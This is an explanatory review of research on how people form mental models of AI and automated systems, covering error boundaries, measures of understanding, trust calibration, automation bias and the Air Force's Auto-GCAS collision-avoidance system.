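An update that fixed half the small circles and changed nothing else would also be 90% accurate, and the worker would still earn 320 cents without learning anything new. Bansal and colleagues define backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. The second update's backward compatibility is 100%, and the first's is 87.5%. They recommend training new versions to avoid fresh errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system.

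The loss can be temporary. Once the worker has learned about the large squares, the first update is worth 360 cents. But in the game, the worker learned the right answer after every decision. At work, people may not discover a mistake for weeks, if ever, and the next update may arrive before they do.

### Newer tests, with translation and language models

Marvin's advice was either right or wrong, and the worker's task was to accept or reject it. This setup fits a medical classifier better than a system that produces text, whose output can contain several errors, only one of which matters. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* still described research comparing different patterns of AI error as scarce.

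Han and colleagues built their test around translation errors that affect a later task. Each of 45 participants worked through 16 French passages, with Whisper's English translation next to the audio. Participants could have any sentence replaced with a professional translation before a separate program answered a question about the passage from the English text alone. A correct answer earned the participant 12 points, minus a deduction proportional to the share of sentences replaced. Participants lost six points if they left in an error that made the program answer wrongly.

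Overall, participants improved over time. People with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. People with only basic French didn't learn where Whisper failed, and tended to replace more sentences to be safe. Participants were best at catching errors visible in the English text, such as an incomplete sentence, and worst at catching errors tied to the topic.

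A French transcript gave people clues about where an error had come from, and it helped them build a mental model more than highlighting the errors in the English did. The highlights raised accuracy, but people relied on them and learned less. Each combination of French ability and type of help had only four to seven people. Some of the improvement may also have come from people getting used to the scoring rules rather than to Whisper.

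Another approach is to tell people about the failures rather than let them find out. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, tended to go wrong on multiple-choice exam questions. People who had the model's help answered no more accurately after this teaching than before. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), suspected that answer accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly predict that the model will fail on a statistics question and still be unable to answer it without the model.

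They therefore kept the same questions and descriptions but asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average gain was large (p = 0.0009). The effect varied greatly by subject, with accuracy rising from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but falling from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the questions.

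The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after online workers gave poor answers in a pilot. Participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and no comparison group repeated the questions without the teaching, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice. GPT-3.5-turbo was also obsolete by the time of the study, and a person who still believed that AI systems fail at elementary mathematics would now have a badly outdated mental model.

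Stringham and colleagues also propose a way to decide which failures are worth teaching. A pattern's coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall within it, and its error ratio is its wrong answers divided by its right ones. "Complex problems" might have high coverage but a low error ratio, which would make it a poor warning. In 4,900 school mathematics problems, they looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. They found five for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together covered 37.6% of its errors, and one for the stronger GPT-4o, which covered 11.2%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that a system may become harder to learn as it improves, because its remaining mistakes don't fall into a few describable groups.

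People also have their own ideas about where the boundary should lie. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on tasks described as difficult or impossible. The participants may have made the assumption about general competence that Brooks warns against applying to machines.

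### Prediction tasks and the base rate

In a prediction task, a researcher shows people some cases and asks what the system will do, or whether it will be right. This is the most direct test of whether someone knows the system's error boundary, but researchers can easily score it badly.

Suppose a system is right in 16 of 20 cases. A user who predicts "right" every time scores 80% without knowing anything about where the system fails. The table compares this user with two others and shows what each would earn under Marvin's payoffs if they accepted the system's output whenever they expected it to be right.

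| User | Failures foreseen (of 4) | False alarms (of 16) | Correct predictions | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "right" | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 cents |
| Knows roughly where it fails | 3 | 3 | 80% | 36 cents |
| Knows the error boundary | 4 | 0 | 100% | 64 cents |

The first two users have the same score, but only one would be useful as a safeguard. A user who knows that the system fails on a fifth of cases, but not which ones, can score even lower. If this user predicts "wrong" for four cases chosen at random, the expected score is 68%.

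So a user's score has to beat the base rate, which is the score anyone could get by giving the most common answer every time. One way to correct for this is to calculate accuracy separately for the system's successes and failures, then average the two. The first user gets 50% by this method (100% on the successes and 0% on the failures), and the second gets 78%. Another is to score the task so that giving the same response every time earns nothing. In Han and colleagues' study, a participant who accepted all of Whisper's translations would have finished with −6 points, and one who replaced every sentence would have finished with zero.

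Four failures are also too few to distinguish knowledge from lucky guessing. A person who flagged six of the 20 cases at random would catch at least three of the four failures about 6% of the time. Researchers can include more failures, as Han and colleagues did by using 16 passages, 11 of them chosen because a translation error led to a wrong answer. But participants may then conclude that the system is much worse than it is.

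Even a high score doesn't show why someone made their predictions. A forklift supervisor might correctly predict trouble in aisle nine without knowing that a reflective door causes it, and would then predict wrongly when the door moved. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for testing whether people understand AI systems, recommends asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. It also recommends that researchers justify their choice of cases, since a test of typical cases will miss what people don't know about rare ones.

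### Inferring beliefs from expected scores

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) estimates what people believe about an AI from their predictions. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to separate each student's ability, *a*, from each question's difficulty, *d*. In its simplest form, the theory gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a − d)</sup>). This chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises the further ability exceeds difficulty.

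Kelly and colleagues replace actual results with expected ones, so that *a* becomes the ability a person attributes to the AI and *d* the difficulty they attribute to the questions. If a user expects an AI to get 9 of 12 questions right on cities and 6 of 12 on mathematics, then in the simple version *a − d* is about 1.1 for cities and 0 for mathematics. These two numbers alone can't show whether the user thinks the AI is bad at mathematics or the mathematics questions are hard for everyone. The user's estimates of their own scores on the same questions help separate these explanations.

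In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and the score of an AI system or another person. The researchers had matched the AI systems to the people for accuracy on each topic. On average, participants who received no feedback expected another person to outscore them by 0.8 points and an AI to outscore them by 3.0 points. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic.

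Participants who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Their initial belief that the AI was superior shrank a great deal, but after all 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people of similar accuracy.

The method can uncover assumptions that people might not state in an interview, such as that an AI is equally good at everything. But it relies on totals. A person who correctly expects 9 right answers out of 12 may know the AI's average but not its error boundary, because they may have no idea which three answers will be wrong.

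### Explaining and drawing

In an explain-back interview, also called teach-back, a person describes in their own words how a system works and why it did what it did. The method can cover all four cells of the matrix, including workarounds that no prediction task would reveal. However, the interviews take a long time to transcribe and analyse, and the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill.

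The interview can also change the understanding it is meant to measure. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, that having to explain one can correct this, and that explaining improves learning. This is useful in training but makes it harder to compare understanding before and after some other treatment.

In a concept map, a person draws the parts of a system and labels the links between them. Researchers can break the map into short statements and count how many also appear in an expert's version. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the counting with an expert's written explanation of a car's cruise control, which contains ten concepts, seven relations and six complete statements, such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. The score depends on what the expert included. All six statements describe how cruise control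 works, so a driver could reproduce them all and get full marks for completeness without knowing that a basic version will not slow down for the car in front.

Different measures of the same person's mental model can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which better diagrams were not associated with better predictions. They also cite Berry and Broadbent, who found in 1988 that people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of a good mental model, especially if the test includes only normal conditions.

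Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, and suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants can be enough for the more laborious ones. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) had earlier favoured prediction tasks followed by interviews. Several studies have since combined the two using a strategy game between software agents. The researchers paused a replay and asked participants to predict an agent's next move, then resumed it and asked what the agent had done and why. This procedure can identify participants who predict the right move for the wrong reason, which a prediction score alone cannot do.

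### Rating scales

Questionnaires take much less effort. On the explanation satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues, people rate how far they agree with each of seven statements, from 1 to 5. The statements cover, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail and whether it shows how accurate the system is. A separate eight-item scale measures trust, and people use a checklist to indicate why they wanted an explanation, with options such as surprise at what the AI did.

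These scales measure how people feel about a system or its explanations, which is useful because people who find an explanation unsatisfying may stop reading it. But Hoffman and colleagues warn that someone can be satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or wrong. The trust scale can also mislead as a guide to understanding because one item reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A user who knew where the system fails would have to disagree, so a high score could come from someone who knows the system less well.

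### Situation-awareness probes and shared mental models

Situation-awareness probes, such as freezing a simulator to ask a pilot for the altitude, test what a person knows about the current situation rather than about the machine. To find out whether a person and a machine share a mental model, researchers sometimes ask both the same question and compare their answers.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) defines shared mental models as models that several people hold in common. Members of a human team who have similar models of the task and of each other can predict what their colleagues will need and do. Georgia Tech's definition includes who in the team is able to do a task and who is responsible for making sure it is done correctly, which an individual's model of a machine may leave out. For example, a supervisor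 and a maintenance engineer could both understand a forklift's sensors perfectly and each assume that the other was checking them.

Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2023) report in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* that research on human teams links better shared models to better performance, but that it remains unclear how the idea carries over to teams that include AI. One difficulty is deciding what counts as the machine's part of a shared model. An autonomous forklift has a map and a list of jobs, but it may have no representation of its supervisor, so the supervisor's view of their respective roles would have nothing to match.

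Srivastava and colleagues found few studies that had tried to measure shared models between people and machines. In one, by Hanna and Richards, people who reported a better shared model with a virtual partner also trusted it more. But the participants rated the shared model themselves, and someone who likes a partner may well rate it highly on everything.

Srivastava and colleagues' own experiment used participants' answers instead of ratings. Participants acted as the commander of a spacecraft in Mars orbit and decided whether a probe should attempt a landing. Some first saw information about the weather, satellite positions and entry angle, and judged whether conditions were safe, before all of them assessed the proposed trajectory. At each point the researchers compared the participant's answer with that of an "AI Mission Computer". In the first of two studies, each with 90 people, the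 computer was always right about the trajectory. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants had to discover. Those who saw the background information first made better judgements and were better at telling when the computer was wrong.

That is useful evidence about how to present information, but weaker evidence about shared models. The researchers scripted the computer's answers in advance. Its answers about conditions were always correct, so agreeing with it on that question only meant being right. Its answers about the trajectory in the second study were often wrong, and a participant with perfect judgement would have agreed with it only 60% of the time, so agreement there was a poor measure of how good the team was.

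Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, tested a three-member team of humans and AI and found that incompatible mental models worsened the team's work. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, object that the usual assessments rely on experts who code a team's behaviour afterwards, which misses how coordination changes from moment to moment. They propose detecting four types of mismatch from what team members say to each other during the task. This method needs dialogue, so it would not work for the supervisor in the cold store when the forklift reverses without sending a message.

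## How does understanding change trust and reliance?

An accurate mental model is useful only if it changes what a person does. Researchers separate trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which means accepting its output or leaving a task to it, because the two can differ. A supervisor may know that the autonomous forklifts misjudge ice and still let one carry on because a lorry is waiting at the loading bay. Another may distrust the whole fleet but use it because the warehouse has no other trucks.

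### How trust leads to reliance

Much of the later research starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. People's beliefs about a system shape how much they trust it, and that trust shapes what they intend to do. They then act on the intention unless something prevents them, which often happens. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand.

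Definitions differ on how much trust depends on understanding. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions in which trust begins with an accurate mental model that lets the operator predict the system. Lee and See give understanding a smaller role and think trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand completely.

Trust in a system can rest on what it has done so far, how it works or why its designers built it. Lee and See call these bases performance, process and purpose, respectively. A night-shift worker who has watched a driverless forklift make a thousand uneventful trips has good reason to trust it without knowing how it steers. But research on trust between people suggests that trust with only one basis is fragile. If the forklift reverses for no visible reason, the worker doesn't know enough about its route software to judge whether it will happen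 again.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

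False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a plant has a leak in one shift out of 200, and its detector catches every leak but also sounds in 5% of the shifts without one. Over 1,000 shifts, it will give five true alarms and about 50 false ones. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times in eleven but will miss all five leaks.

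Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the system can do calibration. Trust that is right on average can still be a poor guide, so they also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A supervisor who trusts the forklifts "fairly well" on both dry concrete and ice has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The supervisor might trust a truck's route-finding but not its pallet detection (functional specificity), and trust the truck less while the freezer door is open (temporal specificity).

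Trust also changes with use. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions freely, checks them more carefully after some bad ones, and relaxes again when the assistant does well. This is sensible if the assistant's quality has changed. But if it was always good at one kind of task and bad at another, the developer needs to learn which tasks it gets wrong (its error boundary) instead of adjusting their overall trust.

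### What case-by-case trust is worth

At a hypothetical coastal radar station, an operator uses software that labels each sensor contact by vessel type. Of every 100 contacts, 80 are ordinary, such as cargo ships on their usual routes, and the software labels 90% of them correctly. The other 20 are unusual, and it labels only half of those correctly. The operator, working alone, gets 75% right in each group.

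| What the operator does | Ordinary contacts right (of 80) | Unusual contacts right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| Accepts every label | 72 | 10 | 82% |
| Accepts labels only for ordinary contacts | 72 | 15 | 87% |

An operator who knows only that the software is right 82% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust on average. The best they can do is accept every label, since 82% is better than their own 75%. If they instead override 18 contacts in every 100 at random to allow for the software's errors, they will score about 81%. Knowing where the software fails would add five more points, which a better estimate of its average accuracy cannot do.

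The five points depend on the operator reliably recognising unusual contacts. On average, taking over an unusual contact adds 0.25 correct answers, while taking over an ordinary one by mistake subtracts 0.15. If operators take over a share *h* of the unusual contacts and a share *f* of the ordinary ones, their score is 82 + 5*h* − 12*f*. An operator who spots 80% of the unusual contacts and misjudges 10% of the ordinary ones gets 84.8%. One who spots 60% and misjudges 30% gets 81.4%, which is lower than the 82% from accepting everything. A vague sense of where the software fails can therefore lower the score, because ordinary contacts are four times as common as unusual ones.

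The example also shows a problem with a common way of scoring reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the best operator in the table over-relies on eight contacts in every 100, because the software mislabels eight of the ordinary ones and the operator has no way to tell them from the rest. Researchers who use this definition may therefore criticise people for following the best policy available to them.

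### Telling people where a system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether short warnings could supply this knowledge. Each of 225 online workers in the United States did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third of the workers on each task had no AI. Another third saw the answers of an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The rest saw the same answers, plus a warning whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI handled badly, such as two woodpecker species that it confused 80% of the time.

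The researchers chose the AI's answers in advance to control its mistakes. Each worker labelled 30 items. The AI labelled 19 of the 20 items in the main group correctly, but only two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. Its real accuracy was therefore 73%, so workers who believed the stated 90% would have overtrusted it.

Workers who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate on reviews and birds than workers without AI, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone. They did not significantly outperform, on any task, workers who had the AI without warnings, so the overall results are weaker evidence for the warnings than they first appear.

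The woodpecker task provides better evidence. Workers without AI could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, and those who also saw the warnings did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. The AI misled people who could do the task without it, and a one-sentence warning about its weakness prevented much of the loss in accuracy.

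The warnings didn't have this effect on fake reviews. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review was either genuine or fake, a worker who reversed all the AI's answers in that group would have been right four times in five. But workers who saw the warnings did no better on those reviews than workers who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues think workers knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it.

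On items without a warning, where the AI was usually right, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between workers who saw warnings and those who had the AI alone. They nevertheless conclude that the warnings made people rely more on the AI for these items. This would be a second benefit of knowing the error boundary, because an operator who knows where a system fails can rely on it more elsewhere.

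Warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. That isn't surprising if people were rating the system as a whole. Someone who learns to trust the AI more on most birds but less on woodpeckers may give the same overall rating as before.

These were narrow classifiers, and language models do far more varied work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes similar reports of expected behaviour for language models, because an ordinary user can predict little about a model's behaviour from a benchmark score of 85%.

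### Trust in the cockpit

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed aircraft designed to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat Aircrafts*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people in an F-16 simulator, half of them military pilots and half people with almost no flying experience. Each commanded four uncrewed aircraft in four missions against enemy air defences. In every mission, they had to tell real targets from decoys among five radar tracks.

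A tablet in the cockpit combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for each track, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the individual readings. After each decision they learned whether they had been right, and throughout the mission they rated their trust from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in those with bad or initially bad ones.

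Scielzo and Lin conclude that the accuracy of early recommendations anchored trust, because a change in accuracy partway through a mission did not significantly alter trust. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had low temporal specificity. However, the anchoring effect needs a clearer test, because a mission contained only five tracks, and two correct recommendations after three wrong ones are not much reason to start trusting a system. The paper's description of the design is also inconsistent. Its table of conditions lists the recommendations in the third mission as inaccurate throughout, while its results section describes the first three as good.

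Trust and reliance were only loosely connected. People who reported more trust in the system on a questionnaire after each mission tended to follow more of its recommendations, but the correlation was 0.48, so trust accounted for about 23% of the variation. Trust ratings given during the missions did not significantly predict whether participants followed the recommendations. Some participants may also have complied because their rules of engagement told them to treat a high score as a recommendation to attack.

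Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, moved from the simulator to live air-combat manoeuvres. The researchers simulated autonomous agents flying the aircraft, and participants had to divide their attention between watching the autonomy and doing other combat tasks. The researchers tracked where they looked and compared flights with and without a system for calibrating participants' attention. With the system, task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

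The improvement in performance is useful in itself, but whether the rise in trust was good depends on how reliable the autonomy was. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland measured trust in live flight from signs such as how often people disengaged the autonomy and how much they cross-checked it. Highland leaves for future work whether that trust was appropriate, excessive or too low. The same behavior could fit more than one of these, since a pilot who rarely looks at the autopilot may know exactly when it needs watching or may have stopped checking.

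### When a little knowledge raises reliance

Learning more about a machine can also make people rely on it when they shouldn't. The people who read how their AI writing assistant worked, for example, had more grammatical errors in their letters. One possible reason is that explanations of how a system works mostly describe it working correctly.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for a similar effect of general knowledge about AI. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft in a partly or completely obscured picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were randomly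 right or wrong.

The researchers estimated how likely people were to switch answers after AI advice, depending on their background.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming or using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

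Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have, in how people rely on AI. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little feel they understand it and follow it too readily, and people who know the most know when to question it.

The curve shows only how willing people were to follow advice. Because the advice could be right or wrong, a switch could correct a mistake or create one. Respondents who had done badly in practice provide more direct support. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

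Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions completely correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale. Nobody was assigned to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways. All the factors in the main analysis of AI advice together explained less than 2% of the variation in whether people switched, so the pattern may be real across thousands of people and still be little help in predicting what one operator will do.

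A generally trusting attitude does not seem to be the main problem. Trusting people may pay more attention than sceptics to evidence about a particular machine. In the same survey, people with above-average trust in AI were noticeably more willing to follow an algorithm described as extensively tested than one described as still in testing. The description mattered less to people with lower trust. Lee and See cite a similar finding from a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

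People who are overconfident in themselves rely on AI too little, unlike people who are overconfident in the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied 249 people and compared the most and least accurate groups, with 63 in each. In the least accurate group, 73% overestimated their own performance, against 11% in the most accurate group. The least accurate group also relied on the AI significantly less, and so missed helpful advice. This is partly circular, because rejecting good advice also lowers accuracy. But training that only tells people to be more sceptical of AI would probably make this group perform worse.

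Chatbots make it easier to feel knowledgeable without learning where the system fails. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The review suggests that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only read a fluent one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

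Feedback may explain part of the difference between these users and the workers in Marvin's game, who learned at once when they had accepted a bad recommendation. If chatbot users don't get such feedback, they become more familiar with the system as they use it but don't learn where it fails. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that over-reliance on automation can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

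### Workload, rank and blame

People may also rely on a machine for reasons that have little to do with how well they understand it. A radar operator with 40 contacts on the screen may accept the software's labels because he has no time to check them. A junior officer may accept a label because a senior officer already has. Operators may also follow the software to avoid blame, since a mistake it suggested can look less like their fault. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, lists the wish to avoid responsibility as a possible cause of over-reliance. If people rely on machines mostly for reasons like these, teaching operators where a system fails will do little to change how much they rely on it.

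*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this objection. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four computer tasks at once, including tracking a target and handling radio messages, while software estimated their workload and could take over tasks. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in only some sessions. The researchers also varied whether the software took over by itself or left the choice to the aviator.

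Showing aviators the automation's reasons increased their workload and did not significantly increase their trust (p = 0.098). Letting them choose whether to hand over control increased trust on a measure that combined several indicators (p = 0.002). So control over the handoff seems to have mattered more than information about the system. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs, but a system that acts in the last moments before a crash, such as the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, leaves no time to get consent.

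Their result is less clear than it looks, because the combined measure depended heavily on how long aviators watched tasks that the software was doing, and the researchers assumed that less watching meant more trust. The two kinds of handoff did not differ significantly in the aviators' own ratings or in the share of time they left tasks to the automation. Aviators who chose the handoff also understood the situation significantly better during the session. Choice may therefore have worked partly through understanding, which would make the experiment poor evidence that the two are separate.

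The evidence on workload and time pressure is mixed. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about four percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and more obscured pictures. But those rounds always came last, and it makes sense to take more advice when the picture is harder to see. In one F-16 simulator mission, participants who felt busier followed fewer recommendations. Scielzo and Lin found no such link in the other missions and suspect that their extra task, avoiding hostile boats, wasn't demanding enough.

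The volunteers in these experiments had no commanding officer to contradict and no inquiry to face if they were wrong, so the results can't show how much such pressures matter at work. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of Patriot air-defence systems contributed to three deaths. They list an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings among the causes. An individual operator who understood the system better might not have changed that practice.

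Pressure and understanding can also affect reliance together. Suppose the radar operator has time to examine only ten contacts in every 100 and must accept the software's labels for the rest. They score 84.5% if they choose ten unusual contacts and 81.3% if they choose ten at random. The workload limits how many labels they can check, and their understanding determines which ones they choose. If a commander forbids overriding the software, the operator scores 82% however well they understand it.

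## How did pilots and engineers come to understand an automatic ground-collision system?

Unlike the radar operator, who could choose which labels to check, a pilot who has passed out in a dive can't make any decisions. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) therefore takes control of the aircraft without the pilot's approval. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that pilots can still switch the system off beforehand. Researchers interviewed both the engineers who developed Auto-GCAS and the pilots who fly with it, so the case shows how each group came to understand it.

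The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### From terrain map to fly-up

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) describes how the system works in five steps. The system first locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It then projects the aircraft's path over the map, builds a profile of the nearby ground, and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, the autopilot makes a last-second recovery, known as a fly-up, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

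To recover, the system always rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at about 5g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. Pilots can override it, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

### Turning pilots' judgement into a rule

The engineers worked from three ranked principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because earlier systems, which only warned of terrain, gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off. Auto-GCAS would be no use if pilots turned it off too, so the engineers had to find out how early a fly-up could start without annoying the pilot.

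In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up manually when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could identify anyone who had pulled up earlier or later than intended. For each run, the engineers measured how much time remained before a hard recovery could no longer clear the ground. The pilots' limit was about 1.5 seconds. If the system takes over any earlier, pilots consider the automatic fly-up a nuisance.

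Previous efforts had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger. A jet diving at 60 degrees and 230 metres per second loses roughly 600 metres while pulling out at 5g, ignoring the time it takes to roll upright and build up to 5g. It must therefore start pulling out by about 600 metres, and a fly-up above about 900 metres would come too early for the pilot. A height limit that saved this jet would keep interrupting one flying level over flat desert at 100 metres, even though that jet is in no immediate danger.

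A better warning wouldn't have solved the problem, because even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react and reliably begin a proper recovery. In the example, the warning would have to sound at about 1,000 metres, before the pilot thought there was any need to act. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no ground warning can be free of nuisance, and that designers have to automate the recovery.

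That conclusion goes slightly beyond the flight tests, which measured when pilots pull up. A pilot might tolerate an early sound better than an early loss of control. But experience with warnings in fighters supports the engineers. A Defense Department review in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes hadn't changed even though many ground-warning systems were added.

The engineers also modelled the software on how they believed pilots think. They assumed that every pilot has a mental model of how sharply the aircraft can manoeuvre, uses it to pick an escape path, and allows a margin for uncertainties such as turbulence or poor visibility. The software likewise models the 5g recovery, checks it against the terrain, and allows a margin for errors in its map, its sensors and its model of the manoeuvre. The margin for all these errors had to fit within the 1.5 seconds. If the errors had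 required two seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between annoying pilots and risking a crash.

Operators usually have to learn how a machine's behaviour differs from their own, but an F-16 pilot can predict Auto-GCAS fairly well by asking what they would do at the last moment. Test pilots said in interviews that the system didn't act sooner than they would have.

### What the engineers believed, and why

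Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 Auto-GCAS engineers and interviewed 12 of them. Most were flight-test engineers, and they had been involved with the system for between one and 20 years. Because they didn't fly, they had little first-hand experience of the system. They said they compensated by being especially careful with data. They also felt responsible for the test pilots, whose job was to push the system to its limits.

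The engineers described their attitude as "healthy skepticism", meaning that they did not trust a new system until they had tested it. They said their first impressions had little effect on how much they eventually trusted Auto-GCAS. They changed their minds because test data indicated that it would prevent 98% of collisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one test programme included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

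The researchers asked the engineers to choose the highest level of automation they would accept for Auto-GCAS on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Eighty percent chose level 7, at which the computer acts and reports afterwards, and 46% predicted that pilots would choose it. In the companion study of test pilots, 65% chose level 7.

The engineers' most common prediction matched the pilots' most common answer, which Niedober and colleagues take as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots. But more than half of the engineers predicted a different level, which means many of them misjudged how much automation the pilots would accept. Level 7 was also close to what Auto-GCAS already did, so both groups were approving a design they had spent years testing. They might not accept the same level in an unfamiliar system.

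### What the test pilots believed

The companion study, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, covers 15 experimental test pilots who had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of two and a half years. They too had learned healthy skepticism in training, but they could test the system by flying it. Lyons and colleagues analysed the same group and found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability and its recovery manoeuvre, which resembled what they had trained to do themselves.

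Both studies asked people to plot their trust in the system against its capability. A diagonal line represented calibrated trust, and a mark below it meant too little trust. The 11 pilots who completed the graph tended to start well below the line and finish just under it. The engineers also ended slightly below it on average.

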